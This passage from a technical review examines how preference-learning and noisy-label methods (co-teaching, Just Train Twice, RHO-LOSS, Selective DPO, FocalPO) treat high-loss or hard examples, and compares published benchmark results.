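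| One and a quarter times | 98.9% | 98.6% | 97.9% |
| One and a half times | 99.4% | 79.4% | 69.5% |

Dropping a somewhat larger share of examples than the noise rate worked better than matching it exactly, probably because the highest-loss examples that would otherwise be kept are also the most doubtful. But when the share dropped was one and a half times the noise rate, the networks trained with pair noise lost two-thirds of their data and their accuracy collapsed.

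Handwritten digits are so repetitive that a network can do without many of them. With preference pairs, the number dropped may matter more. With 40% of the labels flipped, Zhang and colleagues got their best RewardBench score, 74.4, by dropping 30% of the pairs. Dropping either 10% or 40% gave 69.8.

Developers also have a much poorer idea of the noise rate in preference data. Estimates for HH-RLHF include about 15%, based on Gemini's verdicts on random pairs, 25%, based on negative mean margins, and 39%, which Pan and colleagues got from Cleanlab, a program that compares labels with a model's predictions. Cleanlab flagged 48% of SHP but only 6% of UltraFeedback. If the true rate in HH-RLHF is 15% and a developer drops 39% of the pairs, the developer discards correctly labelled pairs that make up at least 24% of the dataset. Zhang and colleagues suggest estimating the rate by having experts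 or a stronger model relabel a random 5% of the pairs, which costs much less than relabelling everything.

How the share of low-loss examples kept changes during training also matters. Yao and colleagues found that random schedules for this share barely improved on training with all the data. They instead search for a separate schedule for each dataset, and allow the share to rise again late in training. Their search needs a validation set with clean labels, which is hard to get for preferences.

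### When both networks make the same mistake

Exchanging lists can't catch a wrong label that has a low loss under both networks. Wu, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperative Learning for Noisy Supervision*, give a formula for a related case, in which several networks average their predictions. If n networks each have an average squared error of r, and any two of them share an error of s, the error of the average is

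s + (r − s) / n.

With r = 0.30 and s = 0.20, two networks reduce the error to 0.25 and ten reduce it to 0.21, but no number of networks can bring it below 0.20. Wu and colleagues also criticise co-teaching for always using both lists, because the network with the worse list passes its errors to the other network.

Researchers disagree about whether to deliberately keep the two networks different. Co-teaching+ trains them on examples where they disagree, while JoCoR pushes their predictions together. In Gui and colleagues' experiments, JoCoR's best accuracy was higher than Co-teaching+'s in 20 of 21 settings across CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Keeping the networks different seems to lower accuracy, perhaps because the examples they disagree on include mislabeled ones, as happened with Decoupling.

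Two reward models are likely to share more mistakes than two image classifiers that start from random weights. If both begin as the same pretrained language model, they differ at first only in the new layer that produces the score. Zhang and colleagues paired a Llama model with a Qwen model of similar size. The pair scored 78.8 on RewardBench, compared with 77.6 for two Llamas and 77.2 for two Qwens. The improvement is small, and models from different companies can still share a bias such as a preference for long answers.

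### Rare pairs and minority views

Small-loss selection also tends to discard unusual examples whose labels are correct. Gui and colleagues found that losses aren't comparable between classes, so ranking all examples together drops too many from the difficult classes. They instead averaged each example's loss over several epochs and ranked examples within each class. When 40% of the labels in some CIFAR-10 classes were wrong and others had no errors, 95.0% of the images they selected had correct labels, compared with 90.6% for co-teaching.

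Ranking losses within each class makes no sense for preference pairs, because it's arbitrary which response comes first. The nearest equivalent would be to rank them within each type of prompt. Suppose a dataset has 950 chat pairs and 50 arithmetic pairs, and the reward model still ranks most of the arithmetic pairs backwards. If the developer drops the 10% of all pairs with the highest losses, most of the arithmetic pairs will be dropped. The model then gets little chance to learn arithmetic, so those pairs keep their high losses and the developer drops them again in the next epoch. Methods that upweight rare groups would instead give the arithmetic pairs more weight.

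More training can fix the arithmetic but not a difference in taste. If 70% of people prefer the longer of two responses and each pair records one vote, the minority's votes have the higher loss, just as flipped labels would. Dropping the highest-loss 30% of such pairs removes every minority vote. A second network doesn't prevent this, because the majority's taste is a common pattern that both networks will learn early.

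Some of the high-loss HH-RLHF pairs that Zhang and colleagues print could be of this kind. In one, a user asks where to hide evidence. The response labeled better gives advice, and the other refuses. Many people would call that label wrong, but an annotator judging only helpfulness might stand by it.

The researchers trained one reward model on the lower-loss half of the data and another on all of it, then used each to train a chatbot. On helpfulness prompts, the chatbot from the lower-loss half beat a set of reference answers 40.7% of the time and lost 21.6%, while the one from the full dataset won 32.0% and lost 25.0%. GPT-4 judged the comparisons, so the results show that dropping high-loss pairs moved the chatbot towards GPT-4's preferences, but not how many of the dropped labels their annotators would have taken back.

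## When does emphasis on hard examples help?

Small-loss selection can keep a model from learning a rare kind of problem, such as the few arithmetic pairs in a dataset of chat. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) does the opposite and repeats the examples that a first model gets wrong. This improved accuracy on rare groups in all four of the paper's datasets.

In one of these, Waterbirds, a model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs. Most of the training images show waterbirds over water and landbirds over land, so a model can do well by looking at the background. Only 1.2% of the images show a waterbird on land. A model with ordinary training was 97.3% accurate overall but only 72.6% on that group.

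Just Train Twice has three steps:

1. Train a model briefly, so that it doesn't memorise the training labels.
2. List the training examples it gets wrong.
3. Train a new model from scratch, showing each listed example several times per pass and every other example once.

The table gives worst-group accuracy, a model's accuracy on the group it classifies least accurately. The last column shows results for group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO), which trains a model to reduce the loss on whichever group currently has the highest average loss. Group DRO needs group labels for all training examples, while Just Train Twice needs them only for a small validation set.

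| Dataset and task | Ordinary training | Just Train Twice | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: type of bird | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| CelebA: blond hair or not | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI: does one sentence follow from another? | 67.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments: is a comment toxic? | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% |

Just Train Twice closed about three-quarters of the gap between ordinary training and Group DRO, but it lowered overall accuracy by 1.5 to 7.6 points.

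### Why repeating the errors worked

On Waterbirds, the first model misclassified 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. These made up only 19% of its errors, but that was still 16 times their share of the training data. Based on the other figures Liu and colleagues report, about 27% of the errors were landbirds on water and just over half were waterbirds on water. A water background doesn't mislead a model about a waterbird, but only 23% of the training images show waterbirds, so the model probably predicted them too rarely. Removing the waterbirds on water from the list of errors lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%.

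Liu and colleagues then replaced every image on the list with a random image from the same group. Worst-group accuracy barely changed, at 86.0%, so the repeated images didn't need to be hard. The first model's errors were useful because they showed which groups needed more weight.

The list worked best when it stayed fixed. Worst-group accuracy was 88.6% when the researchers updated the list every 50 passes through the data, but 77.1% when they updated it every 10. A method that always trains on the examples with the highest current loss reached 75.9%. Waterbirds on land made up between 1% and 10% of the examples it selected, compared with 19% of the fixed list.

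The validation set was just as important. Liu and colleagues used it to choose the number of repeats and the length of the first training run. When they tuned these settings for overall accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, lower than ordinary training achieved when tuned for the worst group. However, a validation set of only 119 images was enough for Waterbirds.

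### What wrong labels do to the list

Suppose someone flips 20% of the Waterbirds labels at random. Easy images, such as landbirds on land, then have four right labels for every wrong one. A first model that hasn't memorised the flips will put only the mislabelled ones on the list. If the second model trains on the list more than four times per pass, wrong labels outnumber right ones for these images. With 10% of labels flipped, the list would have to appear more than nine times per pass.

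This experiment is from *Improving Group Robustness Under Noisy Labels Using Predictive Uncertainty* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2022). The last column is for the paper's own method, END.

| Flipped labels | Ordinary training, worst group | Just Train Twice, worst group | Just Train Twice, overall | END, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.7% | 84.6% | 86.5% | 82.8% |
| 10% | 64.8% | 56.5% | 67.0% | 84.2% |
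| 20% | 64.9% | 6.0% | 13.5% | 83.2% |
| 30% | 62.9% | 2.7% | 10.7% | 81.8% |

An overall accuracy of 13.5% on a two-class task means the model had learned the task largely backwards. Showing the listed examples only once is the same as ordinary training, so a developer with a clean validation set could avoid this collapse by using fewer repeats, but would lose much of the benefit for rare groups.

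END also trains twice, but it repeats the examples the first model is most uncertain about, whether or not the model agrees with their labels. Oh and colleagues prove, for a simple linear model, that wrong labels are no more common among the most uncertain examples than in the whole dataset, but are more common among those with high loss. For preference pairs, the corresponding choice is between emphasising pairs with a score difference near zero and emphasising pairs with high loss. END's first model must not memorise labels or become overconfident, so the researchers changed its loss function and averaged several snapshots of the model.

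Real annotation errors cause a milder version of the same problem. In *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities*, Chen, Kruengkrai and Yamagishi (2022) applied Just Train Twice to MultiNLI and to FEVER, where a model decides whether evidence supports a claim. They looked for outliers, which are examples whose features in the model were far from the average for their label. In FEVER, they found annotation errors in 24 of 100 outliers and 1 of 100 other examples. One claim that a song was released in 1968 was labeled as supported, although the evidence dated the song to 1998.

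Chen and colleagues removed about 2,000 outliers from each list before repeating it. Worst-group accuracy rose from 75.5% to 77.3% on MultiNLI but stayed at about 50% on FEVER. Removing outliers can also remove unusual examples with correct labels, since 76 of the 100 FEVER outliers were not annotation errors.

### High loss as a way to save time

Some researchers give priority to high-loss examples to speed up training rather than to help rare groups. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *When does loss-based prioritization fail?*, tested a method called Selective Backprop, which computes the loss of every example but is more likely to train on those with a high loss. They used the CIFAR-10 photographs and replaced some labels with random ones. These are the best test error rates:

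| Training method | Original labels | 25% random labels | 50% random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 4.3% | 8.5% | 13.3% |
| About half, favouring high loss | 4.3% | 9.0% | 14.7% |
| About a third, favouring high loss | 4.4% | 12.3% | 33.7% |

With the original labels, training on a third of the examples gave almost the same accuracy with a third of the updates. When half the labels were randomised, training this way more than doubled the error rate. Hu and colleagues confirmed that the method selected corrupted examples more often than clean ones. The 2021 workshop version of *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning* found that most of the highest-loss images had wrong labels at 10% noise. It also reports that training on those images gave much lower accuracy than training on random ones.

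Selecting examples by uncertainty fixed much of the problem for random labels but not for corrupted images. When Hu and colleagues replaced half the photographs with random pixels, selecting by uncertainty did slightly worse than selecting by loss. A model can be uncertain because an example contains nothing to learn, as when both responses in a preference pair are gibberish.

### Group labels don't solve the problem

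Group DRO doesn't have to find rare groups through a model's errors, because it already has their labels. But it still uses the loss to decide which group needs more weight. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, flipped training labels at random and compared it with their own method, POTER. The table gives worst-group accuracy:

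| Flipped labels | Group DRO, Waterbirds | POTER, Waterbirds | Group DRO, CelebA | POTER, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.6% | 90.9% | 89.3% | 90.4% |
| 10% | 72.9% | 89.4% | 66.9% | 87.6% |
| 20% | 54.3% | 87.9% | 59.5% | 82.8% |
| 30% | 52.2% | 85.3% | 54.8% | 78.2% |

At 30% noise, Group DRO scored 52.2% on Waterbirds, below the 62.9% that ordinary training reached in Oh and colleagues' experiment, although the two set-ups differ. Small groups are especially vulnerable to label noise if a developer infers group membership from the recorded label. About 73% of Waterbirds images show a landbird on land. Flipping a tenth of those labels would add mislabelled images equal to about 7% of the dataset to the waterbird-on-land group, which otherwise makes up only 1% of it. Group DRO would then give extra weight to a group made up mostly of landbirds.

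POTER weights each training image by how similar its features are to those of validation images from the rare groups with the same label, not by its loss. A landbird on land mislabeled "waterbird" doesn't look much like a real waterbird on land, so it gets little weight.

Jo and colleagues also flipped labels only in the rare groups. With 60% of those labels wrong, POTER reached 78.3% on Waterbirds, while a method that corrects labels by comparing neighbouring training images fell to 7.5%. Most neighbours in a rare group had wrong labels, so comparing them reinforced the errors. POTER had a validation set with correct labels and known groups.

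### Subtracting the loss that training can't remove

A high loss doesn't show whether a model could learn an example by training on others like it. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues estimate this with a second model in the 2022 version of *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning*. They train the second model on held-out data. Their method, reducible holdout loss selection or RHO-LOSS, gives each example the score

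current model's loss − held-out model's loss.

| Example | Current loss | Held-out model's loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Right label, not yet learned | 2.0 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| Right label, already learned | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

Selecting by loss would pick the mislabeled example first. RHO-LOSS picks the second example, because a model trained on other data assigns that example's label a probability of 74%, compared with 14% for the current model.

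The formula comes from asking which example would most improve predictions on the held-out data. Let e be the label of a candidate example and h the held-out labels. Bayes' rule gives

log P(h | e) − log P(h) = log P(e | h) − log P(e).

The left side is how much better the model would predict the held-out labels after learning the example. The right side is how much better it would predict the example's label after learning the held-out data, and calculating this takes much less compute. It equals the example's current loss minus its loss after the model has also learned the held-out data. Mindermann and colleagues approximate that second loss with a model trained only on the held-out data, so they can compute it once before the main training starts.

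At each step, they draw a large batch and train on the tenth with the highest scores. These are the final test accuracies:

| Dataset | Random selection | Highest loss | RHO-LOSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original labels | 87% | 90% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10, 10% noise | 85% | 28% | 91% |
| CIFAR-100, 10% noise | 50% | 4% | 60% |
| CINIC-10, 10% noise | 78% | 16% | 82% |
| Clothing-1M, labels from the web | 70% | 65% | 72% |

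Both parts of the score are necessary. When the researchers selected examples only for a low held-out loss, accuracy on the noisy CIFAR-10 data was 62%, lower than with random selection. Selecting this way avoids wrong labels but keeps favoring examples the model has already learned.

The held-out model doesn't have to be very good. The one used for Clothing-1M, a dataset of a million clothing photographs, learned from a tenth of the same noisy data and was only 62% accurate. Random errors in its training data do little harm, but if the errors follow a pattern, the model can learn them and give wrong labels a low loss. A wrong label could then score 2.0 − 0.3 = 1.7, the same as the learnable example.

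RHO-LOSS can also select too few examples from the rare groups that Just Train Twice was designed to help. Mindermann and colleagues made a version of CIFAR-100 in which 20 of the 100 classes supplied 80% of the images. RHO-LOSS chose somewhat fewer images from the rare classes than random selection did, while selecting by loss chose more. The held-out data contained few images from these classes, so the second model, which was trained on that data, hadn't learned them well. Mindermann and colleagues suggest using balanced held-out data when every group matters equally.

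### Does preference data meet the conditions?

In these experiments, emphasis helped when most of the emphasised examples were labelled correctly, or when a signal other than the loss showed which examples were worth learning. Developers also needed a trusted validation set to decide how much emphasis to use. Preference data often doesn't fully meet any of these conditions.

The labels in HH-RLHF are less reliable than those in the successful experiments. The audit by Song and colleagues suggests that about 15% are wrong, and Just Train Twice did worse than ordinary training on Waterbirds with only 10% flipped. But when a model contradicts a label, the label is probably wrong less often in HH-RLHF than in the flipped Waterbirds data. The first Waterbirds model made errors on about 5.5% of the clean training images, so with 10% of labels flipped, about two-thirds of the labels it contradicted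 would be wrong. The rough estimate for a DPO model on HH-RLHF was 26%, because preference models make more mistakes on correctly labelled pairs, which then also have negative margins.

Some hard preference pairs resemble photos of waterbirds on land, which a classifier gets wrong when it relies on the background. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) reports that when reward models strongly contradicted a label, they were usually following the rule that longer responses are better. Giving these pairs more weight could teach a model that the shorter response is sometimes better.

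Length differs from the background of a photograph, however, because some people really prefer longer answers. *BA-DPO* (2026) reports that the longer response won 73% of MultiPref judgments in which it had at least one and a half times as many words. If a first model always favours the longer response, it will mispredict the other 27%. Counting each of those judgments three times would give them more total weight than the 73% (3 × 27 = 81). If nothing else in the responses explains why the shorter one won, the second model will learn to prefer short answers, even though most judgments favoured the longer one. On Waterbirds, the bird determines the correct label, so a model can learn the rare group without getting the common one wrong.

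A trusted validation set is also hard to find. Setting aside part of HH-RLHF isn't enough, because its test labels seem no more reliable than its training labels. A developer would need to relabel some pairs carefully, or use tasks with answers a program can check, such as arithmetic. The set would also need enough pairs from each group that matters.

Reducible loss could provide the missing evidence about which pairs a model can learn. Gao and colleagues already compute a held-out loss, and subtracting it from the current loss would give a RHO-LOSS score, but none of the preference methods above do this. *Data Selection via Optimal Control for Language Models* (2024) applies the full formula to ordinary training text, using a second model trained on a set of sample instructions and answers. In the closest preference experiment, Zhang, Wang and colleagues estimated how much each UltraFeedback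 pair would help on validation pairs.

A preference version of RHO-LOSS would treat contested pairs differently from small-loss selection. Suppose 70% of people prefer response A, and the held-out model has learned this. Its loss is 0.36 on a vote for A and 1.20 on a vote for B. If the current model scores the responses equally, its loss is 0.69 on either vote. Subtracting the held-out losses gives RHO-LOSS scores of 0.33 for A and −0.51 for B, so the method picks the vote for A. But if the current model overestimates the probability of A at 80%, the scores become −0.13 and 0.41, and the method picks the vote for B. This pulls the model back towards the 70–30 split, whereas small-loss selection would keep discarding the minority's votes. It only works if the held-out model has learned the split correctly.

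### Ties with known labels

A developer can also build pairs whose correct label is known in advance. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, create ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ only in something irrelevant. A model that gives one of them a higher score must be relying on the irrelevant difference. During training, each response has an equal chance of being the labelled winner, so the average loss for a tie with margin m is

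−½ [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)].

The loss on a tie is lowest at a margin of zero, where it equals 0.69. At a margin of 2 it is 1.13, so training can reduce it by about 0.43. For a tie, unlike an ordinary pair, a larger absolute margin always means more reducible loss. Moya and colleagues therefore select the ties with the largest absolute margins under a DPO model trained only on the original pairs.

In one experiment, a small Llama model chose between two hotels. Price, distance and star rating largely determined which hotel was better. Seven other details, such as the age of the building, went with better hotels in training and worse ones in the test. The researchers made ties by copying the better hotel's profile and replacing those seven details with another hotel's. Adding 500 random ties to the training data gave 74.6% test accuracy, while adding the 500 with the largest margins gave 92.1%.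 In a second task, where the irrelevant feature was the number of emojis in a response, random ties gave 59.3% and those with the largest margins gave 68.4%.

Moya and colleagues knew which details were irrelevant because they had designed the tasks. Shortening an ordinary chatbot answer or changing its tone, however, can make it better or worse. A large margin might then reflect a real difference in quality, and training on the pair as a tie would teach the model to ignore that difference.

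## What happens when preference training favours, drops or reroutes hard pairs?

Liu and colleagues directly tested extra weight on hard pairs in DPO. They trained one model with the focal factor (1 − p)^γ, where p is again σ(m), the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. This factor upweights pairs that the model ranks against their labels. They trained another model with the factor p^γ, which downweights those pairs. Upweighting did worse than plain DPO, and downweighting did better.

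The table compares FocalPO, the downweighting version, with DPO and with SimPO, a DPO variant that has no reference model and averages log-probabilities over the length of a response. The first two columns come from AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with its own. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. Arena-Hard is similar but uses 500 harder prompts.

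| Model and method | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DPO | 47.5% | 48.2% | 33.1% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SimPO | 47.5% | 53.7% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, FocalPO | 49.8% | 54.7% | 34.6% |
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 18.6% | 20.6% | 16.4% |
| Mistral-7B, SimPO | 21.4% | 21.5% | 17.0% |
| Mistral-7B, FocalPO | 20.1% | 22.5% | 17.1% |

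FocalPO's clearest gain over DPO is a 6.5-point increase in length-controlled win rate with Llama. The 2.3-point gain in raw win rate is less certain, because a win rate near 50% on 805 prompts has a standard error of about 1.8 points.

### An uneven comparison

The upweighting version used γ = 1, while FocalPO used γ = 0.05. We can see how much this difference matters by comparing the weights that the losses give to pairs with different margins. Differentiating FocalPO's loss gives a weight of p^γ · (1 − p) · (1 + γ log p).

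| Loss | Weight at +2 | Weight at 0 | Weight at −2 | Weight at −5 | Ratio of −2 to +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upweighting, γ = 1 | 0.03 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 36 |
| Plain DPO | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 7 |
| FocalPO, γ = 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 6 |

Upweighting raised the ratio fivefold, but FocalPO lowered it by only about a fifth. The experiment is therefore evidence against strongly upweighting misranked pairs, but it provides little evidence about mild upweighting, such as (1 − p)^γ with γ = 0.05. Liu and colleagues used the same learning rate for both versions, which may have suited one better than the other.

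The FocalPO paper describes the method as giving the most weight to pairs with margins near zero. With γ = 0.05, however, its formula peaks at a margin of about −2.2. At the β = 0.01 used to train Mistral, a pair reaches that margin only if the loser gains 220 in log-probability relative to the winner. For most misranked pairs, FocalPO therefore probably just reduces the weight, which still grows as the margin falls. A 6.5-point gain with Llama is surprising for such a small change, and some of it may come from the learning-rate search run for each method.

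### Dropping the hardest half

Gao and colleagues leave out hard pairs. Their method, Selective DPO, ranks pairs by held-out loss and trains only on the easiest ones, in order of increasing difficulty.

Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Mistral, Qwen, Llama and Gemma) all did better when trained on only the easiest 60% of the Argilla pairs, or the easiest 50% of UltraFeedback, than on the full dataset. Shuffling the easy pairs worked about as well as sorting them, so the benefit came from leaving out the hard pairs, not from the order.

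These are the AlpacaEval 2 results for two of the models, trained on UltraFeedback:

| Method | Mistral-7B, length-controlled | Mistral-7B, raw | Llama-3-8B, length-controlled | Llama-3-8B, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1% | 12.5% | 18.2% | 15.5% |
| DPO with labels corrected by ArmoRM | 15.4% | 13.1% | 19.1% | 15.9% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 20.8% | 22.0% | 20.3% |
| Selective DPO | 27.1% | 28.9% | 24.9% | 25.3% |

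Selective DPO's gains over DPO are large, at 7 to 16 points. Part of the gains may come from longer answers, which Gao and colleagues acknowledge Selective DPO tends to favour. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores answers from 1 to 10, Mistral got 7.4 with Selective DPO and 7.3 with DPO. Gao and colleagues also took the DPO scores from the original SimPO paper instead of rerunning DPO, so the training runs may differ in more than the choice of pairs.

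### Would flipping the labels have revealed the errors?

Gao and colleagues argue that the hardest pairs do harm mainly because they exceed the model's capacity, not because their labels are wrong. To test this, they flipped the labels of the hardest 40% of the Argilla pairs and trained Mistral again. Performance still dropped when training reached those pairs.

But flipping every label in a group also breaks the ones that were right. The dataset has about 7,000 pairs, so the hardest 40% contains 2,800:

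| Share of the 2,800 labels that are wrong | Wrong labels before flipping | Wrong labels after flipping |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 280 | 2,520 |
| 26% | 728 | 2,072 |
| 50% | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| 70% | 1,960 | 840 |

Flipping the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs helps only if more than half of those labels are wrong. If exactly half were wrong, a fifth of the whole dataset would be mislabelled, which could easily do serious damage, yet the test would show no change. The rough estimate for HH-RLHF was that 26% of the pairs a DPO model contradicts are mislabelled, and at that rate flipping would nearly triple the number of errors. The test therefore rules out only that most of the hardest 40% are mislabelled. Flipping did help reward models trained on HH-RLHF, but there the researchers flipped only the fifth of pairs with the lowest mean margin.

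In a more informative second experiment, Gao and colleagues used the reward model ArmoRM to identify wrong labels in UltraFeedback and flipped only those. This gained less than one point (second row of the results table), far less than dropping the hard half. Either wrong labels explain little of the damage, or ArmoRM misses many of them. It would miss any error it shares with the AI judge that rated the responses. Having people carefully relabel a few hundred of the hardest pairs would settle the question more cheaply than training more models.

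Gao and colleagues also ruled out two simpler explanations. Changing the learning rate didn't prevent or delay the decline. Mixing random pairs into every batch didn't either, though it should have helped if the model was forgetting the easy pairs.

### Larger models can use more of the data

The best evidence for the capacity explanation comes from Qwen models of three sizes. Gao and colleagues trained each model on the Argilla pairs from easy to hard and scored it with ArmoRM during training. Performance peaked after the easiest 64% of the data for the 3-billion-parameter model and after 81% for the 14-billion-parameter one. The same pairs are mislabelled whichever model is trained, so wrong labels alone don't obviously explain why the larger model peaked later.

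The pairs between those two points may be like the addition problem, correctly labelled but too hard for a small model. The hardest 19%, which didn't help even the largest model, could still be mostly mislabelled, because a more capable model contradicts fewer correct labels.

The exact percentages are uncertain because Gao and colleagues found each peak by fitting a parabola to scores from ten runs. The pairs were also in order of difficulty, so a model that simply benefits from longer training would peak later too. In a separate test, though, a 7-billion-parameter model did slightly worse with pairs ranked by a 3-billion-parameter model than with its own ranking, which supports the idea that hardness partly depends on the model.

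### Dropping a few pairs from each batch

A developer can also drop hard pairs during training, without ranking the dataset first. RAPPO, which Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Keep the Best, Forget the Rest*, introduced, does this in each batch:

1. Find the pairs for which π₀(w) / π₀(l) is at or below a threshold, usually 1. At 1, these are the pairs whose loser the reference model finds at least as probable as the winner.
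2. Sort those pairs by their current loss.
3. Drop the q pairs with the highest loss and train on the rest.

RAPPO uses small-loss selection with an extra condition. It drops a pair only if the reference model also disagrees with the pair's label. A weakness is that pairs whose preferred response is longer will usually meet this condition unless the developer averages the probabilities per token.

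Zhu and colleagues report that the toxicity of generated text fell from 6.3% with DPO to between 2.3% and 2.6% with RAPPO. They also varied the number of pairs RAPPO drops from each batch of 32. The average reward score was 1.55 for SimPO, 1.66 when RAPPO dropped one pair, 1.68 when it dropped two or four, and 1.64 when it dropped eight. Most of the gain came from removing the single worst pair, about 3% of the batch. This pattern fits a few damaging labels better than a large group of pairs beyond the model's capacity.

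The results on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, are harder to interpret. Helpfulness was 34.8% higher than with DPO. The harmlessness score was 21.0% lower, which is an improvement only if a lower score means less harm.

Zhu and colleagues describe the pairs they remove as the most ambiguous, but a very high loss means that the model assigns a high probability to the opposite label.

### Easy pairs win even when the labels are right

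In *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues avoid the problem of wrong labels by treating a reward model's scores as the truth. They measure a pair's difficulty by the gap between the scores of its two responses, with a larger gap meaning an easier pair. Easier pairs consistently trained better models than harder ones did, especially when the base model was small. Training on the easiest 20% often matched or beat training on the full dataset. Easier pairs kept their advantage when the researchers made the reward estimates noisy.

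If the labels follow the oracle's ranking, none of them is wrong, so label errors can't fully explain why hard pairs do badly.

Another possible reason is that training on a close pair improves the model much less, even when the label is correct. If training moves one percentage point of probability from the loser to the winner, the model's expected score rises by 0.01 times the gap between their scores. That is 0.05 for a gap of 5 but only 0.005 for a gap of 0.5.

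Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, give a statistical reason as well for preferring pairs with large, consistent score differences. Starting from the Bradley–Terry model, they show that the loss measured on a sample of such pairs is closer to its expected value. Reward models trained on pairs with large differences were more accurate on three open models. *Less is More* (2025) also recommends pairs with large margins for DPO, and combines several reward models to reduce the noise in each one's scores.

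These studies are evidence against emphasising close pairs, but they provide less evidence about pairs that the model hasn't learned yet. For example, the correct sum of two long numbers is far better than a garbled one, so an oracle would rate that pair as easy. The same pair is hard by held-out loss if the model ranks it backwards.

The oracle study also covers group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which a model writes several answers to a prompt and learns from how each one scores relative to the group's average. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) appears to contradict the oracle study. It reports that training with GRPO on the hardest examples gave the largest gains, up to 47%, and that the easiest gave the smallest. But it measures the difficulty of a prompt, by having the base model attempt it several times. If a model always answers a prompt correctly, every answer gets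 the same score and the model learns nothing from that prompt. GRPO also uses scores on new answers, so training doesn't depend on stored preference labels that could be wrong.

### Keeping only the hardest tenth

Qi and colleagues do the opposite of Selective DPO. They keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest DPO margins, also called implicit reward gaps, and drop the rest. Their reward-model results on RewardBench were fairly close to those from the full data, but their DPO results were better. The trained model was an 8-billion-parameter Llama, and GPT-4o judged its answers to the AlpacaEval 2 prompts. Each cell gives the length-controlled win rate, then the raw one:

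| Dataset | Hardest 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.9% / 16.7% | 16.6% / 15.5% | 17.8% / 16.5% |
| Skywork | 20.6% / 19.4% | 19.6% / 18.6% | 18.1% / 17.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4% / 19.5% | 17.5% / 17.5% | 18.4% / 16.8% |
| RLHFlow | 19.9% / 19.4% | 18.6% / 18.1% | 18.7% / 17.9% |

The hardest tenth beat the full dataset in seven of the eight comparisons. A random tenth also beat it in four, so some of the advantage comes from training on less data rather than from choosing hard pairs. *Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) compares five difficulty scores for ordinary fine-tuning, without preference pairs, and finds that random sampling often beats selecting by these scores.

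With the hard pairs, win rates were 0.8 to 2.0 points higher than with a random tenth. The standard error of a single win rate is about 1.4 points, so any one of these gains could be due to chance. Chance is less likely to explain gains on all four datasets.

Training reward models on only the hardest pairs may make them worse at judging reasoning. On Skywork, the model trained on the hardest tenth scored 0.779 on RewardBench's difficult chat comparisons, against 0.689 for the full data. On reasoning it scored only 0.614, against 0.835 for the full data and 0.634 for a random tenth. The hardest tenth also did worse than a random tenth on reasoning with SHP and RLHFlow. It beat the full dataset on 11 of the 20 RewardBench scores in the main results table, or 55%, although Qi and colleagues put the figure at over 67.5%.

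### Were those pairs really near the boundary?

Qi and colleagues argue that the DPO weight peaks at a margin of zero. Their argument leaves out negative margins, but their ranking includes them. If the ranking model contradicts more than 10% of the labels, every pair in the lowest tenth has a negative margin, and selecting that tenth leaves out all the pairs near zero. The DPO model that Song and colleagues trained contradicted about a third of the labels in HH-RLHF, so a rate above 10% is quite likely on human data such as SHP.

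If so, the experiment tests emphasis on misranked pairs, and it is more impressive that these pairs beat a random sample. That result suggests that many of their labels were right.

### The same ranking, used in opposite ways

The loss falls steadily as the margin rises, so sorting pairs by highest held-out loss gives almost the same order as sorting them by lowest signed margin. If both teams had measured margins with the same model, Gao and colleagues would first drop the same tenth of pairs that Qi and colleagues keep.

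But the two studies used different models. Gao and colleagues trained theirs on the other half of the same dataset, so a pair with a high loss breaks a pattern in that dataset. Qi and colleagues used a Llama model that had already been trained on other preference data, so a low margin may only mean that the preferences it learned differ from those in the dataset.

Suppose the labels in a dataset consistently favour short answers, while the outside model has learned to favour long ones. A pair whose preferred answer is the shorter one would then have a low margin under the outside model and a low held-out loss. Qi and colleagues would keep it as hard because of the low margin, and Gao and colleagues would keep it as easy because of the low loss. Both would be right to keep it, because its label agrees with thousands of others.

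Qi and colleagues tried three outside models, from the Llama, Gemma and Tulu families, and got similar reward-model scores of 0.749 to 0.759. They didn't try a model trained on the dataset itself, which would have tested this explanation.

They list Selective DPO among their baselines, and it did worse than training on the hardest tenth of pairs on every dataset. But they describe it as choosing pairs by policy margin and reward-model uncertainty, which isn't how Gao and colleagues describe their method. They also limited it to 10% of the data, whereas Gao and colleagues had kept half of UltraFeedback and warned that keeping too little leaves only the simplest examples.

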